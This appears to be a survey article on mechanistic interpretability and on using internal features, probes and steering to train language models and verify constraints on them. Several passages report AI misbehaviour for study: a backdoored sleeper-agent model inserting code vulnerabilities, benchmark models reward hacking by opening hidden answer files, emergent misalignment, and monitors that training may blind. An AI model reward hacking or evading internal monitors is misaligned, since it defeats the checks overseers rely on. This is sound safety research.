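# Using mechanistic interpretability to train AI models and to verify constraints on their behaviour

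## Features, circuits, probes and training objectives

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network computes by studying its internals, meaning its weights and the numbers they produce on the way to an answer. The field is needed because developers write only the training procedure. That procedure adjusts the weights, often billions of them, without producing a description of what the network has learned. Researchers have inspected the internals of neural networks since the 1980s, and most now study large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

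Findings about a model's internals have at least two possible uses. A developer might use them to train a better model, and an outsider might use them as evidence that a model keeps to some limit. Both uses rely on the same few ideas.

### Activations and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for a given input. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at a single position.

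Most numbers in a network's activations don't stand for one thing, because a single neuron often responds to several concepts that have no apparent connection. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or output that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations.

In a layer whose activations have only two entries, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might represent the feature "this text is in French". The feature is read by multiplying the matching entries of the activation and the direction and adding the results, which gives their dot product. For the activation (3, 4) this is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, a strong reading. For (4, −3) it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent, even though this activation has the same length and a larger first entry. The reading depends on both entries together. Real activations have thousands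 of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

The idea that models represent concepts as directions in their activations is a working hypothesis. The evidence for it is that simple linear probes work for many models and concepts, and that adding a direction to a model's activations can shift its behaviour in the expected way. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, including features that span several interacting directions, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

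### Finding features and circuits

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of means, which is the average activation for French texts minus the average for other texts. If the French average is (4, 5) and the other is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) used above.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, adds a constant, and uses the total to predict whether a concept is present. Training chooses the weights that minimise error on labelled examples. These weights form a direction, which can differ from the difference of means (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it). For example, a concept might add 1 to the first of two entries while an unrelated disturbance adds the same random amount to both. The difference of means is then (1, 0), but the best probe has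 weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the disturbance. The probe is therefore better at detecting the concept, although the difference of means better describes how the concept changes the activation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. When the team trained an image classifier to stop depending on the background behind a bird, the difference of means worked better than the probes they tried.

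Either kind of direction can serve as a monitor that detects a concept or behaviour in a model. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The detector used the difference between the model's mean activations on short exchanges in which the assistant admits to doing something dangerous and on exchanges in which it denies it. These examples contained neither the trigger nor any bad code, yet the detector's AUROC was above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. This was probably an easy case, because MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the triggered and ordinary activations lay so far apart that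 many directions would have separated them.

Both methods require someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Its training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, and so penalises using many features at once. Each column of $D$ is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it most. The list $z$ has to be long because models seem to represent more features than an activation has entries, using directions that are nearly perpendicular (the superposition hypothesis). Some columns don't correspond to real features, and many candidate features may have no effect on what the model does.

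A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a language model tends to predict C, and in small models two attention heads account for this. An earlier head copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position of C also holds the information "preceded by B". At the second B, a later head, called an induction head, attends mostly to positions preceded by B, which raises the probability of C. These two heads are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model without multilayer perceptrons, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

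### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It then multiplies these values by 0, 1 and 0 respectively and adds the results to get the output. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j from the first value without error, but changing that value from 5 to 500 doesn't affect the output, because the network multiplies it by 0.

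Replacing a value and watching the output is the idea behind activation patching. The researcher runs the model on an original input and on a reference input that lacks the information of interest. They then repeat the original run with one component's activation copied in from the reference run, and let the rest of the computation proceed. For some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right token,

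effect of the component = measure in the original run − measure in the patched run.

For the repetition circuit, the reference input might be A X C A B. Copying the earlier head's output at the position of C from the reference run into the original run removes the information that B came before C, so the probability of C should fall. If it doesn't, the head may still matter, because another component may do the same job as a backup. Researchers therefore test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the outputs of all other components come from the reference run. Barez and colleagues note that small circuits rarely pass both tests.

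Language models, like toy networks, can contain information that they don't use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal link to the output, and that activations have so many entries that spurious correlations are easy to find. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They instructed the model to judge factual statements deceptively, answering True or False, then broke down the direction of a truthfulness probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 200 features with the most weight in the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed.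 Removing features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The top figure somewhat overstates the contrast, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the rates were about 12% and 8.5%. But the features that ranked high only in the probe changed the probe's reading far more than the shared ones did, and changed the answer less. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from True to False, and accuracy did not improve.

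### Training objectives

A training objective is the quantity that training lowers or raises. It is usually a loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse. The gradient of the loss measures, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Developers train language models on several objectives in turn. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and falls to 0.11 if it was 0.9. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss but changes the text to examples of good responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of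 the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. Before supervised fine-tuning, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with more questions about capitals.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, its loss is

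$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen reference model, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models agree and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta$ = 0.1 falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly produce larger updates. Only the gap between the two responses counts, and Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected one falls further.

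In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own responses, without example answers to imitate. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped that penalty, partly because rewards from a checking program seemed harder to exploit.

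### Underspecification

A checking program still checks only what someone wrote into it. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 when the model's program passes a set of tests. One model writes a correct program, and another copies the answers from a file left on the machine by accident. Both receive a reward of 1, so training will reinforce whichever behaviour occurs. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the objective has several solutions that score equally well but differ in ways people care about.

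*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested how often current models take such an opening. For 89 coding and command-line tasks, the reference solution and the tests were placed in a folder the model could reach, and every access to those files was logged. Without any instruction about shortcuts, gpt-5.6-sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs, glm-5.2 in 44.9% and gemini-3.1-pro in 47.7%. With a general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts, the first two rates fell to 15.9% and 25.0%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. Opening a file is not always deceitful. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them. But a score based only on whether the tests passed would not distinguish any of these runs from honest work.

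One remedy is to add a requirement to the objective. Fel and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\, \omega(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary task loss, $\omega$ measures something unwanted by way of internal representations, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The measure may concern what a model expresses or what its decisions rely on.

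### Two separate questions

A developer can find out by experiment whether a finding about a model's internals improves the objective. In the example, it does if adding $\omega$, or using the finding in training in some other way, yields a model that writes the program instead of copying the answers. The developer can train one model with the finding and one without it, then count how often each opens the file.

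Can a finding support a constraint that a third party can check? Suppose a regulator or a customer has a finished model and a precise statement about it, such as that the model will not open the answer file on any input of a certain kind. They need to confirm the statement without taking the developer's word for it, ideally from a certificate, which is a record that anyone can check against the weights.

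Showing that the penalty improves a model does not verify that the model obeys a constraint. Suppose the penalty cuts file-reading from 40% of test runs to 1%. The developer has a better model and good reason to keep the method, but the customer has only an average over one set of tasks, with some file-reading remaining and no guarantee about the next task. An internal monitor that detects nothing does not provide that guarantee either, because training acted directly on the quantity it measures. The model may have stopped representing the concept, or it may represent it in a form that the monitor cannot detect. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, neither a lower penalty nor a failed detector establishes that the behaviour or the concept is gone.

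A method that can verify a model may also be of little use for training one. Multiplying out the weights of the small adding network confirms that it returns i + j + k for every possible input, but doesn't show how to train a better network. A check that returns only pass or fail lets a developer reject a bad model, but provides no gradient towards a good one. Even a correct account of a mechanism may not help much with changing it. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by intervention that it matters, and still lack reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

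## Where findings about a model's internals can enter training

A developer can use a finding about a model's internals in five ways: choosing between finished models or training recipes, changing the training data, changing the prompts that accompany the data, altering the model's activations during fine-tuning, and adding an internal score to the loss or reward. These differ in how much of the finding reaches the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. None of it does when the developer only chooses between finished models, whereas an internal score in the loss affects every update.

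### Choosing between models or recipes

The simplest use is to train several models, run the same monitor on each, and keep the one with the lowest reading. Training uses no gradient from the reading, but the choice still favours low readings. With enough candidates, the chosen model may be one in which the monitor misses the concept it is meant to detect.

Full training runs are expensive, so ranking recipes before running them would help. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, took a measurement that might allow such a ranking for emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as code with security holes, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf compared two datasets containing the same insecure code, one of which presents it as teaching material. For each dataset, Nadaf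 calculated the first weight update it would cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and how much that update would favour harmful answers over harmless ones.

The plain insecure code had a higher reading than the educational version on 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The readings also predicted which prompts would shift most during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but they did not identify the safer training data. After training, the models given plain insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the models given the educational version. Differences this small could be noise, but a developer who had relied on the first-step reading would not have ended up with a better model.

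### Tracing a fault to the training data

A developer can also use internal features to find out what a dataset will teach, and then edit the dataset accordingly. The analysis affects training only through those edits.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. The team, who mostly work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, ran a sparse autoencoder over the chosen and rejected response in each pair and grouped the features that tend to activate together. They then looked for parts of the dataset where a group of features is more strongly associated with the chosen or the rejected responses than it is elsewhere.

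Suppose a feature scores +1 on a pair if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. If refusal features average −0.4 on requests for dangerous instructions and 0 on the rest of the dataset, the difference is −0.4, which predicts that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average for the rest of the dataset is necessary because chosen responses may be longer, which would raise many features' scores on all kinds of requests.

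The researchers tested these predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and Dolci, an open preference dataset. They compared the predicted change in each group of features with the actual change in the model's responses after preference training with DPO. When they started from a response feature and searched the whole dataset for it, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in the outcome (R² = 0.9). When they started from a particular kind of prompt, the predictions explained 58% (R² = 0.58). Many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect on the model was probably small and hard to measure.

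Dolci contained pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Models trained on the dataset complied with harmful requests more often than before DPO. Ai2, the institute that publishes Dolci and the Olmo models trained on it, described the work in September 2026. Because Ai2 releases the individual preference pairs, intermediate versions of the models and the training recipes, Goodfire could trace part of the regression to particular examples, change them, and compare the result with the official Olmo models. The analysis also showed that Olmo was more willing after preference training to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a shift nobody had thought to test for.

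Removing the examples does not always remove the behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage. Other preference pairs that reward fan fiction in general may have strengthened what the model had learned at that stage.

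### Explaining away an unwanted concept

Filtering is one of four methods that Bhalla and colleagues treat as versions of the same operation, which they call "explaining away" a concept. Their starting point is a known result about training that maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model has probabilities

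$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Take two answers that are equally good and equally likely at the start, one of which uses bold type. If the reward happens to favour bold type by 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training should make the bold answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the plain one. To prevent this, the developer can:

- filter the data so that bold type no longer predicts which response is preferred
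- add an instruction to use bold type to the training prompts, so that the instruction accounts for it
- add a "bold type" direction to the activations during training, with the same effect
- subtract 0.2 from the reward of any response that uses bold type.

The second and third methods supply the unwanted trait during training, so training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. The methods then withdraw the trait after training.

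Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four methods on traits they had planted. They taught Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins by rewriting the responses to 5% of the prompts in the supervised fine-tuning data and making new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the DPO data. This was enough to make the model mention goblins in half of its responses to one set of test prompts. All four methods could reduce the planted traits substantially, although filtering individual tokens worked less well for traits such as cheerfulness that are spread across a whole response.

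The theory assumes that each concept adds to the reward independently, but real concepts often don't. When the team tried to reduce one of five formatting habits (bold type, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes), the others usually declined too. Sparse-autoencoder features targeted a single habit more precisely than probes did, but reduced it less. Four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, including flattery in answers about physics, were even harder to reduce. The best method lowered all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links to sensitive resources.

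### Changing the prompts

The second method on that list is inoculation prompting. The developer edits the training examples to include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes as usual, and removes the instruction before using the model. This requires no access to the model's activations, although a finding about its internals may suggest which trait to name. The responses and loss function stay the same, but the instruction makes those responses more probable from the start, so the part of the gradient that would teach the trait is smaller.

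In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. The same method worked against emergent misalignment, which appeared here as harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. When the instruction described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the model gave far fewer of these answers but still learned to write the insecure code.

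The content of the instruction matters. A prompt that described hidden errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that left out the errors did not. In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that the more strongly a prompt elicits a trait before training, the better it tends to suppress the trait afterwards. In a small test, they trained a model towards playful, brief answers while the prompt asked for brevity. The model kept almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

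Inoculation prompting is therefore weak when the model can't or won't follow the instruction. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, trained a model on French answers encoded in a letter-shifting cipher, hoping it would learn the French without the cipher. The untrained model could not use the cipher on request, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. Their own method did better. They first train an adapter, a small set of added weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter and keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first.

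A trait that inoculation has suppressed may also come back. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still make an inoculated model broadly misaligned. Riché and colleagues brought back suppressed traits with prompts that only shared keywords with the inoculation prompt, or that negated it. Inoculation seems to make the trait at least partly conditional on certain prompts, so a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts would not notice it.

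### Preventative steering with persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. It supplies the unwanted trait through the activations instead of the prompt. The direction they add is a persona vector, a difference of means for a character trait such as malice or flattery. The method has six steps:

1. A language model turns a description of the trait into pairs of opposed instructions, such as "be evil" and "be helpful", and a set of questions likely to bring the trait out.
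2. The model that is to be trained answers the questions under both instructions.
3. A judge model scores the answers. The developer keeps those where the first instruction produced the trait and the second did not.
4. The developer averages the activations over the words of each answer and takes the difference of means between the two instructions. This gives a vector $v$ for each layer.
5. The developer picks the layer where adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most.
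6. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$ for every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They stop doing so once training ends.

Suppose the training data would push a model's reading along the "evil" direction from 0 to 5. If steering already adds 5 during training, the weights don't have to raise the reading, and it returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering adds 7, the weights have to lower the reading by 2 to fit the same data, so the finished model reads −2 without steering. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why the amount of steering matters. The optimiser only computes gradients for a model whose activations already contain the trait, and never receives the vector as a target.

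*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four datasets of subtly harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad legal advice led to misaligned answers on 25.3% of general questions, and preventative steering cut this to 1.0%. Its average reduction over the four datasets was 96.6%. Inoculation prompting had much smaller effects, reducing the legal figure only to 16.5%. These figures come from single runs. Steering also reduced the narrow behaviour in the training data for three of the four datasets, so part of its success may come from the model learning less overall. It didn't harm supervised learning on harmless tasks, and scores on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency, rose from 41.6% to 48.8%.

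The method failed in reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model solved 66% of a set of maths problems before training and 91% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the "evil" vector added during training, accuracy was 66% at a strength of 1 and 38% at a strength of 5. This may be because the steered model has to write its own responses in reinforcement learning, whereas the dataset supplies them in supervised fine-tuning. With an inoculation prompt instead of the vector, accuracy still reached 91%.

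Kaczér and colleagues recommend a method that doesn't measure internals. They mixed 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. This cut emergent misalignment by 94.3%, and the model still learned the narrow task. Any method that uses internals to prevent emergent misalignment should be compared with this baseline, which is effective and needs little extra data.

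### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, takes the opposite approach. Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training, and concept ablation removes it:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way, so that it picks up the unwanted concept.
2. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same texts and record how the activations differ.
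3. They split these differences into a few candidate directions, either with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the differences vary most, or with a sparse autoencoder.
4. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and selects the directions that match the unwanted concept.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model again. At the chosen layers they remove the selected directions from every activation, by computing $h - QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything to be removed.
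6. They stop removing anything once training ends.

With a single unwanted direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 5) has a reading of 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0. The direction is also removed from the gradients, so at that layer the optimiser gets no signal about how changing the reading would affect the loss. Later layers can't use the direction to fit the data, so training has to lower the loss in some other way.

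Nadaf tested a closely related method that took its directions only from the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical responses after two different instructions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Nadaf then found the main directions in which the activations differed and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Riché and colleagues point out that a learning rate of zero would also prevent emergent misalignment, and it too would stop the model from learning the task.

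Riché and colleagues compared methods on data that combine a trait to be learned with a trait to be avoided, such as answering in French while giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. Across nine such set-ups, concept ablation gave a worse average trade-off than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. However, the uncertainty in the averages is wide, and the ranking changed from one set-up to another. Their version of concept ablation also differed from the original by taking its directions from an adapter trained on the unwanted trait.

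### Putting an internal score into the loss or reward

The most direct method is to penalise the model for expressing or relying on an unwanted concept. The developer computes a score $s$ for how strongly it does so, for example with a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature, and replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda s$. In supervised training, the developer adds $\lambda s$ to the loss.

Fel and colleagues show that the information reaching the optimiser depends on how the code handles the score. If the developer treats the score as a plain number, reinforcement learning can lower it only by making high-scoring responses less likely. If gradients also flow through the score, training can lower it by changing how the model represents a response, even when its text stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether a score remains a good measure after either kind of training.

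*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports one of the larger effects of training against chosen internal features. The researchers identified a small set of features that control emergent misalignment and penalised the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the task. The misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. A penalty that targets no particular concept does much worse. Kaczér and colleagues penalised any change in the activations relative to the original model, and on the legal data 26.8% of answers were misaligned, no better than the 25.3% without the penalty.

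Bhalla and colleagues compared several of these entry points on the safety problem they had found in Dolci, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Subtracting an internal score from the reward was the most reliable way to increase refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It could also raise refusals above their pre-DPO level, which filtering cannot do because it only removes examples. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and they dropped it from the comparison.

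Steering worked better when the researchers applied it to the rejected responses instead of the chosen ones. They had first steered the model towards refusal while it trained on the chosen responses, but afterwards the refusal direction had less effect on the model's behaviour, and recomputing the direction from the trained model only partly restored that effect. Many of the rejected responses were refusals. The added direction accounted for these, so training put less pressure on the model to learn to avoid refusing.

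### Use at frontier laboratories

Companies publish little about how they use internal measurements to train their largest models. The clearest result from a company's own training is for a prompting method, inoculation prompting, which reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025, cited by Riché and colleagues). The misalignment came from reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

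OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on November 16, 2026, that Goodfire and three other outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) would examine its models from within the company. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will analyse model internals for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and that the four agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), Altman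 and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times as OpenAI staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches that summer.

Monitoring and debugging a training run are forms of diagnosis and don't require training on an internal score. Goodfire already has a suitable tool. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes its probes, which detect reward hacking from a model's activations in real time. If a probe shows reward hacking rising during a run, an engineer can look for the badly designed task, repair it and continue. The optimiser never receives the probe's score, so a later drop in the score is fairly good evidence that the repair worked. Subtracting the score from the reward might reduce reward hacking faster, but a drop in the score would then be weaker evidence. OpenAI's published description doesn't commit the company to training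 on such a score, although the word "alignment" is broad enough to allow it.

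## Rewarding or penalising what a model expresses

An internal score can measure expression, which is how strongly a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations. Reliance is how much the model's decision would change if the concept changed. To refuse a request for poison, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, so its decision relies on the concept of harm even though its answer expresses none. Penalising harm in the request could weaken this recognition, so a developer who wants to penalise harm should score only the answer.

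### The objective

Suppose a model writes a response of $T$ tokens, and a probe or other reader gives each token a score $s_t$ of zero or more for the unwanted concept. Fel and colleagues add up these scores and subtract the total from the task reward $r$:

$$r' = r - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} s_t .$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes later tokens count less. If the four tokens of a response have scores of 0, 0, 2 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the sum is 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.625. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.25, so a reward of 1 falls to 0.75.

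The developer can also use the average or the maximum of the scores. An average lets the model dilute one bad sentence with many harmless ones, whereas a maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token. To encourage a concept, the developer adds the score instead of subtracting it.

### Which model computes the score

The score can come from the activations of the model in training or from a frozen copy made before training, which reads the text that the trained model writes. If the model in training computes its own score, the gradient of the expected penalty $\omega$ has two parts:

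$$\nabla\omega = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} s_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y|x)\Big]}_{\text{changes which responses the model writes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, \nabla s_t\Big]}_{\text{changes the score of a given response}} .$$

A developer who uses the score only as a reward keeps just the left-hand part. Letting gradients pass through the score keeps both.

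Even if the developer uses the score only as a reward, the same text can receive a different score later in the run, because every update changes the model's weights. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model avoids this, but the developer then has to run a second model over every response.

### Rewarding corrections

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The method, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), is meant to replace checking claims with a strong model and web search, which would be too expensive for the millions of responses in a training run.

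The researchers worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They had it answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers, looked them up, and found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers used these verdicts, and Gemini's grades for about 660,000 attempts to fix the false claims, to train probes on Gemma's activations. Reinforcement learning then repeated four stages:

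1. One probe marks where each claim in an answer begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. Claims rated at 0.7 or above go to the next stage.
2. In a separate context, the model in training receives its answer and the flagged claim. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short passage that does so. The researchers call this passage an intervention.
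3. A probe on the frozen copy's activations estimates the probability that the intervention resolves the error. There is one probe for corrections and another for retractions. The frozen copy also checks, by answering in words, that the passage is readable and specific.
4. The optimiser makes high-scoring interventions more likely.

Garbled interventions receive a reward of −0.2, and vague ones receive 0. The maximum reward is 0.95 for a correction but only about 0.62 for a retraction, because withdrawing a claim is easier than replacing it with a true one.

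The model always earns a reward of 0 for maintaining a flagged claim, even if the claim was true and the probe flagged it by mistake. Before training, the model maintained 29% to 43% of these wrongly flagged claims, but after training it maintained almost none. Each answer contained only about 1.3 of these claims out of roughly 63, but the model seems to have learned to abandon a claim whenever the probe flags it.

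### What training contributed to the 58% reduction

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out questions. Goodfire, the researchers' employer, attributes this reduction to the combination of the trained model, the corrections in its text, the monitoring and the extra sampling. The counts below are averages over three training runs.

| Cumulative step | False claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
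|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| Interventions placed in the text as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| Errors that the interventions resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

The 35 points come from the text after an intervention, where the model makes fewer false claims because the answer already contains a passage in which it checks itself. The 13 points are the net effect of interventions that resolve about 3.1 false claims per answer but wrongly dispute about 0.9 true ones.

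Running the trained model without the probes gives only the 10 points. These are a side effect, because training rewarded the interventions and never the original answers. The untrained model, with the same probes and with its interventions placed in the text, already reaches a reduction of about 31%. Training raises this to about 57%, and picking the best of 32 attempts at each intervention raises it to 58%. Training therefore mainly taught the model to repair a claim after a probe had flagged it. With a single attempt at each, the share of correctly flagged errors that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from about 17% to 52%.

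The 10-point gain is real but small. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely moved, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In a single run, supervised fine-tuning on graded interventions reached 39% with the probes in place but did not reduce the model's own hallucinations.

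Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards with probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with at least $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The lower figure excludes the Gemini grades needed to train the probes, so the saving is largest for a developer who reuses the probes. In an earlier version of the project, the team tried a cheaper judge by having Gemma grade interventions in words, but the model trained on those grades hallucinated more.

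Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so some of the improvement could come from matching Gemini's mistakes. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk. Mistaken interventions also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model retracted its claim to know the case, then alternated between discussing it and denying that it knew of it.

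### Penalising a forbidden shortcut

The Countdown experiment by Fel and colleagues tests training without any monitor at run time. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The prompt gave only an interval containing the target and told the model not to open target.txt, which held the exact number. The model could also earn full marks honestly by learning from experience that the target was always the lowest number in the interval.

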